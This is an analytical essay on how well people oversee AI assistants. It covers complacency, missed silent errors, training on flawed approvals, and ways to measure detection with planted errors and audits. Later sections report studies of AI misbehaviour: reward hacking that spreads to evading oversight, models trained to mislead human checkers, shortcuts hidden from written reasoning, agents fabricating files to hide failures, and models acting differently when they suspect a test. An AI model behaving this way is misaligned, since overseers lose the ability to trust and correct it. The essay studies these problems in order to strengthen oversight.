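It's hard to tell whether people miss a machine's failures because they trust it or because the failures are rare, since people trust machines that rarely fail. The classic experiment on automation complacency, run by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh in 1993, got around this by varying how consistent the machine's reliability was. People flew a simulated aircraft, steering and managing the fuel while an automated system watched the engine gauges, and they were supposed to notice when the system failed. Its reliability stayed constant for some people and went up and down for others.

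After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability were much worse at noticing its failures than people whose system's reliability varied. When watching the gauges was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied. A good record therefore seems to have led people with other tasks to shift their attention to the steering and the fuel. Principals always have other tasks too, since they use an assistant to free up time for them.

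For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users about times when they had accepted an AI system's work without much thought. One had examined the work closely at first, but said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked in the background. Some users chose not to think much about the work when the task was unimportant, and one called it a problem of discipline rather than awareness. Others realised only afterwards that they had accepted work too readily, including one whose AI system had cited an article that didn't exist.

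Trained professionals also miss errors. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies in which pilots made errors around 55% of the time when an automated aid was wrong, even though the information they needed to catch the mistake was in front of them.

Complacency can look like a sensible decision to stop checking a reliable system. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment knew how accurate their AI was and had little money at stake, so their reduced effort may have been reasonable. We can call reduced monitoring a mistake only if we know that more attention would have been worth the effort. Parasuraman and colleagues' participants were supposed to catch the failures but let them pass, so their inattention is less likely to have been reasonable.

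### Skills that fade without practice

In the 1983 essay *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge considered what the operator of an industrial plant still has to do once machines do most of the work. The operator has to watch for problems, which people do poorly over long periods, and take over when something goes wrong. Taking over needs more skill than routine operation, but the operator no longer gets the practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, whose operators hardly ever step in, may need the most spending on training. The essay reports no experiment of its own, although a lot of later research started from it.

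The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI system to mark possible growths on the screen. After it was introduced, the doctors used the system in some examinations but not in others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

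Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of 648 patients. If the two groups of patients were alike, the doctors were missing adenomas in about one in five of the patients in whom they would previously have found them.

But the groups may not have been alike, because patients were not randomly assigned to examinations with or without AI, and there was no comparison group of doctors who never used the system. The doctors were also busier, which may have made them hurry. The number of examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first three months to 1,382 in the next three. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients in the later period, a smaller share than they had found without it in the earlier period. Since these systems usually help doctors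 find more, this suggests something else changed, such as the patients or the workload.

Three months is also a short time to forget something they had done thousands of times. The doctors may have kept their skill but paid attention differently, because they had got used to waiting for the system to mark growths. That would matter just as much to their patients, but it would probably be easier to reverse.

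The World Economic Forum gives the hypothetical example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and gradually gets worse at noticing missing clauses. This worry is plausible but has no data behind it. With email, the principal is likely to lose knowledge before skill. Someone who stops writing to clients will still know how to write a polite letter two years later, but may not know what a client currently pays or that he has fallen out with his business partner. Without those facts, the principal can read an incorrect message carefully and still miss the error.

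### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic tested how well people check the commands of a coding agent. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm and gave them coding work in an environment set up for the study. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, one routine approval request was replaced on the screen with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. (Approving it did nothing dangerous, because only the text had changed.)

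Only 143 of 1,053 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command they were shown. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and did equally well however long the session had lasted.

Fatigue, rarity and trust could each explain the decline during sessions, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The decline is the smaller part of the problem, because about 83% of testers approved the command even early on, before they had much chance to get tired.

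The artificial setting probably explains some of that. The testers weren't working on their own code, and deleting a made-up project harms nobody. A tester who noticed the danger could reasonably have approved the command anyway to get on with the job, and Anthropic would have counted this as a miss. A developer whose own files were at risk would presumably refuse more often. But people also tend to behave better when they know someone is evaluating them, which would make the testers look more careful than ordinary users.

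Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since the automated reviewer it was promoting lets its agents work longer without stopping. It chose the commands itself and doesn't report how many harmless commands the reviewer would have blocked in the same sessions. That figure matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have caught 100% of the dangerous commands.

Some evidence from real work, where users had projects at stake, also supports this. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. However, users had chosen their own settings and an AI model graded the harm, so the comparison isn't controlled.

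In this experiment, people rarely caught what the automated reviewer missed. The reviewer let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers refused six of them, about 5%. They refused about 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked. The commands the reviewer missed were apparently harder for people to catch too, so having every tester act as a second check would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

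So a low refusal rate for dangerous commands is believable. But 13.6% is not a suitable value in the formula for a person's own inbox, because it measures how strangers respond to one kind of request when they have nothing at stake.

### Where checks for silent errors break down

The dangerous commands were visible to anyone who read the request, but silent errors are harder to catch. After their interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues ran an experiment on silent errors in which 36 people with at least basic knowledge of the programming language Python used a coding agent to write short functions.

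Each person did six tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct function, one with an error that made the automatic tests fail, and one with a silent error that the tests missed. The order varied from person to person. The researchers told participants that the tests covered only basic functions and that passing them didn't guarantee correct code. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on examples of their own and question the agent. They moved on when the tests passed and they were satisfied with the code.

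Participants fixed the silent error in 28 of 71 usable cases (39%). They were almost as confident when they failed, and in 34 of the 43 misses (79%) they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at four or five out of five. Time spent was a better indicator of whether they had fixed the error, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they had and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they hadn't. Finding an error also creates work, so five more minutes would not necessarily have helped them fix the others.

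One task was to add up a gym member's charges, refunds and cancellations. The agent's function ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Running the supplied example again wouldn't reveal this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. The researchers used what each participant typed, ran and asked to work out how far they had got towards a test like that:

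- In six of the 71 cases, the participant relied on the required tests alone.
- In 23, they did some general checking, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to "check" the code.
- In five, they tested a sensible worry about the task, but the wrong one.
- In five, they produced a result that exposed the error and didn't recognise what it meant.
- In four, they recognised the error but failed to fix it.
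- In 26, they tested the right thing, understood the result and fixed the error. They fixed the last two errors by other routes.

Twenty-nine of the 43 misses happened because participants hadn't looked at anything specific to the task. When they had evidence of the error in front of them, they recognised it in 30 of 35 cases. Their difficulty was working out where to look. A principal has the same difficulty with a message that quotes last year's price. To catch the error, the principal has to think of opening the price list, because rereading the message won't help and asking the assistant whether it is sure probably won't either.

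Fatigue and rarity can't explain much of this, because there were only six tasks and the agent got two-thirds of them wrong. Such frequent errors should also have kept trust low. Skill seemed to matter. Beginners fixed about 17% of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Frequent use of AI agents made no difference. A principal's detection rate may therefore be well below 80% before any of the four causes has had time to lower it.

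The rate also depends heavily on the error. Participants fixed the refund error in nine of 12 cases, but in a task where the function wrongly merged back-to-back gym classes, they fixed the error in only one of 12. The experiment used six different errors, so a slightly different selection could have changed the 39% substantially.

Dissanayake and colleagues also tested whether a visible failure makes people more alert. Participants fixed a silent error in 12 of 24 cases (50%) when it came in the task right after the visible failure, and in one of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. The researchers suggest that a failure does make people more alert, but that the effect may wear off after a single success.

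This result would be striking if it held up, but the 11 cases come from only six people, and one more success would have doubled the rate to 18%. The figures also don't fit very well with the explanation that participants' extra alertness wore off. Participants fixed 39% of the silent errors that came before a visible failure, so they should have returned to about that rate, but they did far worse. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, so chance probably accounts for much of it. The researchers call the evidence suggestive.

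### Reasons to doubt the pessimistic reading

The same experiment provides the best evidence that people can get better at catching errors. After the first round, the researchers showed participants how their three solutions had done. In the second round, participants fixed nearly twice as many silent errors.

| Stage the participant reached | Round 1 (36 cases) | Round 2 (35 cases) |
|---|---|---|
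| Checked more than the required tests | 33 | 32 |
| Checked something specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence of the error | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the error | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed the error, by any route | 10 | 18 |

Their checks were better in the second round, though no more frequent. They recognised the error in 19 of the 20 cases where they had evidence of it, compared with 11 of 15 in the first round. This improvement didn't require changing the agent or forcing them to slow down.

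Part of the gain may be specific to the experiment. One participant who had failed a task in the first round began to suspect "a trap in the questions", which is reasonable in a psychology experiment but tiring to keep up when reading one's own mail. By then, participants had also had more practice and had received a report on what they had missed, which a principal doesn't normally get when errors are silent. Their average confidence barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09 out of five, so they had become better at checking but not much better at judging how well they had checked.

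Much of the older research is also less discouraging than its reputation suggests. Mackworth's participants recovered completely after a break. Parasuraman and colleagues' participants caught failures very well when they had only one task. Caruso and colleagues found that when targets are rare, people become reluctant to report them but can still see them largely as well as before. These limits come from how people usually check, and a principal can change when and how they check. Lost skill or knowledge is harder to overcome, but the evidence for it is the weakest of the four.

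Fewer errors can get through even when the detection rate falls, if the assistant also makes fewer errors. The principal who reads all 200 messages lets two errors through at an error rate of 5%. If the error rate falls to 2%, there are four errors to find, and fewer than two get through if the principal notices more than half of them. At the radiologists' detection rate of 70%, 1.2 errors get through. At the 39% from the experiment with silent errors, 2.4 do, and at the 13.6% of Anthropic's testers, 3.5 do. Whether a better assistant leads to fewer delivered errors can therefore depend on which of these detection rates is closest to the actual rate for email.

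None of these experiments observed people checking messages sent in their own name to people they know. Principals have more at stake than paid testers and know their own affairs better than a volunteer knows a gym's billing rules, so they might catch many more errors. But they also check alone, between other tasks, for months, and rarely find out what they missed. If principals who had used a good assistant for a year still noticed most of its few remaining errors, the pessimistic reading would be wrong about them.

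## What the system learns when checking is poor

An error the principal misses first does harm when the message is sent. If the assistant also learns from the principal's corrections, missing the error can do more harm later. The assistant gets fewer corrections to learn from, its records show the missed errors as approved work, and training removes only the errors people notice.

### Fewer corrections

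A principal who catches eight errors a week gives the system about 400 corrections a year. If the principal sensibly stops reading the messages, the system gets no corrections, even though it still sends some that are wrong.

Without corrections, the assistant stays the same while clients, prices and preferences change. Nobody can tell from the record whether this matters, because a week without corrections could mean either that the assistant made no mistakes or that the principal wasn't checking.

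This is the mildest of the three problems, because the assistant learns nothing false from a lack of corrections. It becomes more serious when the software counts the lack of a correction as approval.

### Missed errors that count as approvals

Developers often count work as correct when users don't object to it. Mitchell and colleagues note that developers judge deployed agents by how many tasks they complete, how often users disapprove and other user behaviour. For its code-completion tool, Tencent treated whatever code programmers left in place as the right answer.

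A principal who reads 200 messages and catches eight of ten errors approves 192 messages, two of them wrong. That is one bad label in 96, and the bad labels are concentrated on the errors this principal finds hard to see. If they were scattered at random, they would probably do little harm, since random mistakes mostly cancel out as the data grows. But if the principal notices last year's price only one time in five, four out of five messages with the old price are recorded as good examples of how to quote a price. Collecting more data adds more of these examples in the same proportion.

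The effect depends on how the assistant learns. An assistant that copies approved messages will copy the old price too. If the developer instead trains it to win approval, training still favours the right price, but only by about 20 percentage points, because the principal approves the old price 80% of the time and the right price nearly always. For an error the principal catches 95% of the time, the gap is about 95 points.

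Training pushes the system toward the wrong version if the principal objects to the right version more often than to the wrong one. For example, a principal who hasn't opened the price list since last year may well "correct" the new price back to the old one.

People sometimes prefer the worse answer. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises research in which human raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, and training on such preferences sometimes made models less truthful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study of real conversations with Claude in which users gave good ratings to exchanges that left their beliefs, values or actions less in line with reality.

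Unread messages make the labels much worse. Under the selective checking plan, the assistant sends 130 routine replies a week, three of them wrong, and the principal reads 20 on Friday. If the software treats every unchanged reply as approved, nearly nine in ten of these errors become examples to follow. Labeling unread messages separately would prevent this.

### The errors that training leaves behind

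Some of the ten weekly errors in the running example may be harder to catch than others. Suppose eight are visible, such as a wrong name or a rude sentence, and the principal catches 95% of them. The other two are silent, and the principal catches 20% of those. On average the principal catches 7.6 visible errors and 0.4 silent ones, for a total of eight out of ten, as before.

Suppose each round of training removes each kind of error in proportion to how often the principal catches it. One round then removes 95% of the visible errors and 20% of the silent ones.

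| | At the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible errors, as a share of messages | 4% | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| Silent errors, as a share of messages | 1% | 0.8% | 0.64% |
| Error rate | 5% | 1% | 0.65% |
| Detection rate | 80% | 35% | 21% |
| Corrections a week | 8 | 0.7 | Under 0.3 |
| Errors delivered a week | 2 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

The detection rate after one round, for example, is (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.20)/1, or 0.35.

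The principal in this example never gets tired or complacent. The detection rate falls only because most of the remaining errors are silent ones, which the principal was always bad at catching. The share of errors that are silent rises from a fifth at the start to more than 98% after two rounds.

The training has still halved the number of delivered errors. But corrections have fallen by about 97%, so the assistant looks far better than it is. A principal who assumed they still caught 80% of errors would estimate that one slips through about every 15 weeks, when in fact one slips through every week.

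Further improvement is also very slow. If a round of training takes 100 corrections, the principal supplies enough for the first round in about three months. The second round takes nearly three years, and the third would take seven. The principal is unlikely to keep reading that long. If each delivered error costs $50, a check now saves about 7 cents on average and costs a dollar, so by the earlier formula the principal should have stopped checking long ago.

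### If fixing one error fixes another

The calculation assumes that fixing visible errors has no effect on silent ones. This is often wrong, because different errors can have the same cause. If the assistant writes messages without looking anything up, it will get both meeting times and prices wrong. Correcting the meeting times may teach it to look things up, which would make its prices more accurate too.

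If silent errors fell by 95% along with the visible ones, the error rate would drop from 5% to 0.25% in one round and the detection rate would stay at 80%. If fixing the visible errors instead removed only half of the remaining silent errors each round, the error rate would still improve greatly, from 5% to 0.6% to 0.17%, but the detection rate would fall from 80% to 45% to 24%. After two rounds, the principal would have a much better assistant but would miss about three-quarters of its remaining errors.

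Training could also have the opposite effect, turning some visible errors into silent ones. An assistant that writes "I think the price is still $400" gives its principal a reason to check. If the principal crosses out "I think", the assistant may learn to leave it out, and the next wrong price will look as certain as a right one. Suppose a fifth of the visible errors that training removes come back as silent errors. After one round, corrections fall from 8 a week to 1, while delivered errors rise from 2 to 2.5. Delivered errors rise whenever more than about 12% of the removed errors come back this way.

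Experiments on reward hacking, in which a model takes shortcuts that score well without properly doing the job, suggest that bad habits can spread once training rewards them. In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers trained models on examples of shortcuts that did minor harm, and the rate of successful shortcuts on tasks where a shortcut did serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. Training only on tasks without oversight also raised the rate of shortcuts that required evading oversight, from 23% to 50%. The tasks were all artificial and similar in structure, which probably helped the habit carry over.

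Evidence on whether such training leads to broader misbehaviour is mixed. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* recounts Anthropic's 2025 finding that models which learned shortcuts in its real coding environments also engaged in sabotage and cooperated with malicious actors. In 2026, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this with openly available models. The models reliably learned the shortcuts, but only some models and runs showed the wider misbehaviour. An assistant that uses old prices without being caught is therefore more likely to get other figures wrong than to start deliberately working against its principal.

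### Wrong answers that became more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests whether training on approval makes errors harder to spot. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a standard way to train language models. People judge a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the developer trains the first model to produce outputs that the second rates highly.

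The researchers used two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program. There weren't enough human judgments of programs to train on, so the researchers watched how people checked the programs. People wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests available.

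They then had 35 experienced readers and 10 computing or engineering students judge work from before and after training, without telling them which was which. The readers had three minutes per question, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

| | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong work that people rejected before training | Wrong work that people rejected after training |
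|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, trained on judgments of similar answers | 6.0 | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Questions, trained on general chatbot ratings | 9.4 | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 70.4% | 52.1% |

The share of work that was correct barely changed. The students tried at least as hard on programs written after training, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds, compared with 540) and writing slightly more tests.

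The figures for wrong work cover only questions and problems the model got wrong both before and after training. If training had only removed obvious mistakes and left subtle ones alone, the detection rate on these cases should have stayed about the same. It fell, so the remaining mistakes had become harder to see, as in the worse version of the calculation, where visible errors become silent.

Wen and colleagues also found that, after training, wrong programs had fewer of the common faults that people look for first and their code was more tangled, so the students relied on tests. In one case, the program written after training passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, down from 58.3%, but it passed every test the student thought of. Arguments for wrong answers were less often self-contradictory, and the invented evidence in them sounded more plausible.

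Both models were small, and the time limits were tight. Rewarding models for passing two simple tests also made it especially easy to succeed without being correct, so a more careful standard would presumably have done less damage. The researchers have some evidence of this, because models they trained on actual correctness improved and misled people far less often when wrong. That points to the flawed approvals as the cause, and suggests that a principal who checks well can train an assistant safely.

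### Shortcuts that go unmentioned

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it to see what the model is doing. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a more recent case in which training acted directly on this reasoning. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common during the training run, but the model kept taking shortcuts, and the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

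Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. If the shortcuts themselves rose by that much, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the training process, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so direct pressure on the reasoning probably made the model mention them less often in the first run. Still, this was one small run that didn't contribute to any released model.

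OpenAI accidentally graded its models' reasoning during training and presented evidence that this had not made them harder to monitor. The AI safety group Redwood Research mostly agreed with that analysis in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. Training on a model's reasoning may therefore do little harm in some circumstances, though it isn't clear which.

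The newest models may also take fewer shortcuts. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That is good news, but we can't infer from a lower rate of cheating how easy the remaining cases are to catch.

An email assistant can have the same problem without any written reasoning. Suppose it attaches a note to a draft saying, "I couldn't open the price list, so I used last year's figure." The principal is annoyed and deletes both the figure and the note. Unless the record shows that the principal objected only to the figure, the assistant may learn that notes like this lead to corrections. The principal should fix the price and say that the note was welcome.

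### The feedback loop

Mitchell and colleagues argue that these problems can make one another worse. A tired overseer approves a plan because it reads well, where an alert one might question it. If developers treat that approval as a success, training favours confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Such output makes it even harder to pay attention, so the next approvals are worse. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever developers want careful approval but measure only approval.

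They call the loop "potential", which is fair, because researchers have measured some of its links but not others.

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Using AI makes people worse at checking | Partly measured. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session, and the Polish doctors found fewer growths after AI arrived, but neither study isolates the cause. |
| Poor checking lets people approve faulty work | Measured. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command, and Dissanayake and colleagues' participants missed most of the silent errors. |
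| Developers train on these approvals | Documented at Tencent and elsewhere, but it's unclear how common it is or how much bad work gets in. |
| Training on approval makes faulty work more convincing | Measured by Wen and colleagues, with small models. |
| More convincing work makes people check less carefully over time | Not measured directly. |

None of these studies follows the same people and the same assistant through the whole cycle. The last step may not be necessary, since Wen and colleagues' students checked as hard as ever and were still fooled. A more capable agent might also exploit poor checking without further training. Mitchell and colleagues cite tests in which agents concealed failures by fabricating files or substituting one source for another, and they warn that an agent able to predict what its overseer won't inspect could hide problems there.

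Developers can weaken the loop by training on the judgments of rested experts, on automatic tests or on feedback from other AI systems, none of which depends on a tired user. Mitchell and colleagues think the shift towards AI feedback makes human feedback an even less reliable corrective. That is true, but the shift also removes one cause of the loop, because an AI reviewer doesn't get bored, although it may share blind spots with the system it reviews.

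Mitchell and colleagues argue that people like fluent, agreeable and confident answers even when these make them less sceptical. This is their reply to another objection, that users can give low ratings to an assistant that makes itself hard to oversee. The reply seems right, because a principal is unlikely to give a low rating to a readable summary that has just saved them an hour.

### When the principal moves

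All of this assumes that the principal's standards don't change. An error is an action the principal would reject after careful examination, so an error can disappear either because the assistant stops making it or because the principal comes to accept it.

In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) worked with 12 people in the UK to build agents that would represent them on questions about household energy. Each person filled in a long survey, and GPT-5 used it to write a description of them. In an interview of about an hour, they corrected the description, answered three test questions and compared their answers with the agent's. If the answers were far apart, Fell's system revised the description using the person's comments, and the agent tried again. Later, each person and their agent separately answered the same new set of questions.

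Ten of the 12 people strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well, one somewhat agreed, and one strongly disagreed. But on the new questions, some agents took their person's side every time and others almost never did.

The agents also resembled one another much more than the people did. They never chose "neither", though people sometimes did. One question was about charging electric cars more slowly when renewable power was scarce. Whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides on it, the agent was in favour and the person against. The agents talked about managing the grid, while the people worried about needing the car in a hurry. Agents did best on questions where the people mostly agreed, and on those questions it matters least which person an agent represents.

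One correction had an unintended effect. A participant opposed a social tariff, a cheaper energy price for poorer households, but the agent kept supporting it until the description specifically included the participant's preference for other kinds of help. In the later survey, the agent opposed a proposal that involved a social tariff, but the participant was neutral on it.

Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine", because taking part made people confident in their agents without showing them where the agents went wrong. Their confidence was understandable, since they never saw their agents' answers to the new questions. The interview was also designed to fix answers that didn't match their own, so by the end they had mostly seen matching ones. But the study has no comparison group of people who received a finished agent, so it can't show that helping to build one increased trust. People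 often answer unfamiliar questions differently from one week to the next, so some of the mismatches may have come from changes in the participants' own answers.

But some of the agreement came from people moving towards their agents' answers. Four participants described their agent's answer as "better" than their own, and some changed their minds. Fell concludes that a person and an agent can come to agree because the agent changes its answer, because the person changes theirs or simply accepts the agent's, or because both change. A count of corrections can't distinguish these cases, since the corrections stop in all of them.

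### Learning or losing control

There's nothing wrong with changing your mind because of something an assistant wrote, just as people do after talking to friends or reading newspapers. One of Fell's participants had opposed automatic control of appliances, but realised after reading the agent's answer that their objection was to control by an outside company, and that smart controls at home would be fine. This looks like learning, because the participant could explain the distinction and could use it later to reject something the agent proposed.

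Another case is harder to judge. A participant thought a social tariff should be cheaper only at certain times of day, partly to stop people from watching television all day. The agent's answer mentioned that poorer households might struggle to change when they use power. The participant agreed that this would make things harder, then said the agent had captured "everything that I would want".

The participant said the agent had described a view they had held all along. The agent may have persuaded them with a good point, but people who have been persuaded normally say so. Fell suspects that people sometimes endorse the view they would like to be seen to hold. Whatever the reason, people who don't notice that their view has changed can't ask whether the change was justified.

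Ruth could be patient with her contractor or not. If her assistant reminds her that he is the only person who understands the wiring, she has a reason for patience that she can check and would find just as convincing from her sister. But after reading a hundred patient notes the assistant wrote in her name, she might gradually come to think of herself as a patient person. No one has given her a reason for that change, even if her sister is delighted by it. Showing Ruth some of her old emails and telling her that the assistant writes this way to everyone's contractors would help. If she still prefers the patient version, it's reasonable to call it hers.

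Looking at many people at once helps a little. If thousands of principals drift towards the same opinions, their assistants may be influencing them. But good arguments also lead people to agree, so the drift alone doesn't prove that the assistants caused it. The drift is more suspicious when the assistant's view ignores the person's circumstances. Fell's agents, for example, gave firm opinions on how fast a person's car should charge without knowing anything specific about the car.

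The risk is probably greatest on subjects where people have no settled view to compare with the assistant's. These are also the subjects people most want to hand over. One of Fell's participants said, "I cannot get my head around energy tariffs", and was quite happy to let an AI system find the best one.

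## Testing whether oversight still works, and repairing it

When corrections become rarer, the assistant may have improved, the principal may have stopped noticing its errors, or the principal may have come round to its way of thinking. Old emails can help to expose a change of mind. To choose between the other two explanations, the principal needs to know the detection rate and the error rate, and an ordinary week of checking reveals neither. The test has three steps:

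1. Measure the detection rate with planted errors.
2. Audit a random sample, and use the detection rate to interpret the result.
3. Between tests, watch for signs that attention is slipping.

### Planting errors

A colleague, a spouse or a program separate from the assistant writes 20 messages that each contain a known mistake, and mixes two a week in with the real drafts. The email software keeps a list of these test messages and never sends one, even if the principal approves it. After ten weeks, someone counts how many the principal caught.

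Suppose the principal caught seven of the 20 planted errors. The best estimate of the detection rate is 35%, but a sample of 20 makes that estimate imprecise. If the true rate were 15%, the principal would catch seven or more only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 59%, they would catch seven or fewer only about 2.5% of the time, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 15% to 59%. That rules out the 80% this principal had assumed, but they could be missing anywhere from about two in five errors to more than four in five. Catching 35 out of 100 would narrow the interval to between 26% and 45%. Halving the width takes about four times as many planted errors.

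Even a rough detection rate lets a reviewer estimate how many errors they miss. If they catch 35% of errors and correct eight a week, there are about 23 errors a week, and about 15 go out uncorrected.

The planted errors have to resemble the real ones. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, detection rates varied enormously between silent errors, so the same principal would score well on 20 misspelt names and badly on 20 subtle billing mistakes. The best errors to copy are those that came to light late, through a complaint or an audit, because the principal has already missed them.

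Planting errors also makes them more frequent, and people catch a larger share of errors when errors are frequent. An assistant with a 1% error rate makes two real errors a week, so planting two more doubles the total. The test therefore probably overstates the share of errors the principal catches in a normal week. A principal who knows about the test may also read more suspiciously.

Planted tests may improve oversight as well as measure it, and airports use them for both purposes. Software superimposes a picture of a weapon on the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, then shows the screener whether they caught it. This gives screeners something to find and regular feedback, both of which are rare on an ordinary shift. However, screeners can become good at recognising the pictures in the software's library without getting better at spotting anything else.

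The feedback may also help a principal, as it seemed to help Dissanayake and colleagues' participants. Mitchell and colleagues call planted errors "canaries" and suggest that a person who misses one could take a break, change tasks or be retrained. They also propose canaries for the agent. For example, someone could delete a file, ask the agent to summarise it, and see whether the agent admits that it can't.

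The software has to keep planted messages out of the assistant's training records, or every planted error the principal misses will be recorded as an example of good work.

### Auditing a random sample

The second step is to draw sent messages at random and read them. Suppose the principal reads 600 and finds nothing wrong. If a share p of all messages are errors, the chance that 600 random ones contain none is (1 − p)⁶⁰⁰. The largest p that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time satisfies

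(1 − p)⁶⁰⁰ = 0.05

which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/600), or about 0.5%. (A handy shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of messages.) A perfect reviewer can therefore be fairly confident that the assistant makes no more than one error a week.

When the reviewer is imperfect, the chance of finding an error in a message is p·d, the error rate times the detection rate, so the calculation limits p·d to 0.5%. With a detection rate of 35%, the limit on p is 0.5%/0.35, or about 1.4%, which is nearly three errors a week. But 35% was only the best estimate. If the detection rate is 15%, the same clean audit puts the limit on p above 3%, or more than six errors a week.

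The limit is roughly 3/(n·d), where n is the number of messages in the audit and d is the share of errors the reader catches, so reading more messages can make up for reading them less carefully. In five hours, the principal could skim 600 messages at half a minute each, or read 100 for three minutes each with the calendar and the price list open. If skimming catches 35% of errors and careful reading catches 90%, n·d is 210 for the skimmed audit and 90 for the careful one, so skimming gives the lower limit.

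But the 35% is an average over different kinds of error. If skimming catches only 5% of wrong prices, n·d is 30, and an audit that finds no wrong prices can't rule out that one message in ten contains one. The careful audit lowers that limit to about one in 30. Skimming is fine for measuring how often the assistant gets names wrong, but silent errors such as wrong prices need the slower, careful audit.

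An audit of 600 messages takes 30 weeks at 20 messages every Friday, and the assistant will probably have changed before it ends. A looser limit for the current assistant is usually better than a precise one for a version nobody uses any more.

### Assistants that suspect a test

These calculations all depend on the audited messages being like the rest. Counterfactual oversight relies on the same condition, so the system must be unable to predict which of its decisions someone will examine.

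*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In the technical paper behind AISI's findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues say some of the decline was faster than they had expected. Recent models are good at noticing tests. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a report on the institute's findings by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it.

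A model can register signs of a test without changing its behaviour. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that developers leave out whether this awareness affects what the model does. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the model's internal states linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, but by cheema's account the company gave little indication of how the model's behaviour changed or in which direction.

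Measurements have found effects in both directions. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task, telling the model that the environment measured agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and used a single test environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

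OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose or an incorrect one shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. So a test that the assistant recognises may make it look better or worse than it is, and the principal cannot know which.

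An audit that underestimates an assistant's errors is more dangerous than one that overestimates them. Suppose an assistant makes errors in 0.2% of the messages it identifies as audited and 3% of the rest. If it correctly identified all 600 audited messages, even a perfect reviewer would have about a 30% chance of finding no errors, while six errors a week went out in the other messages.

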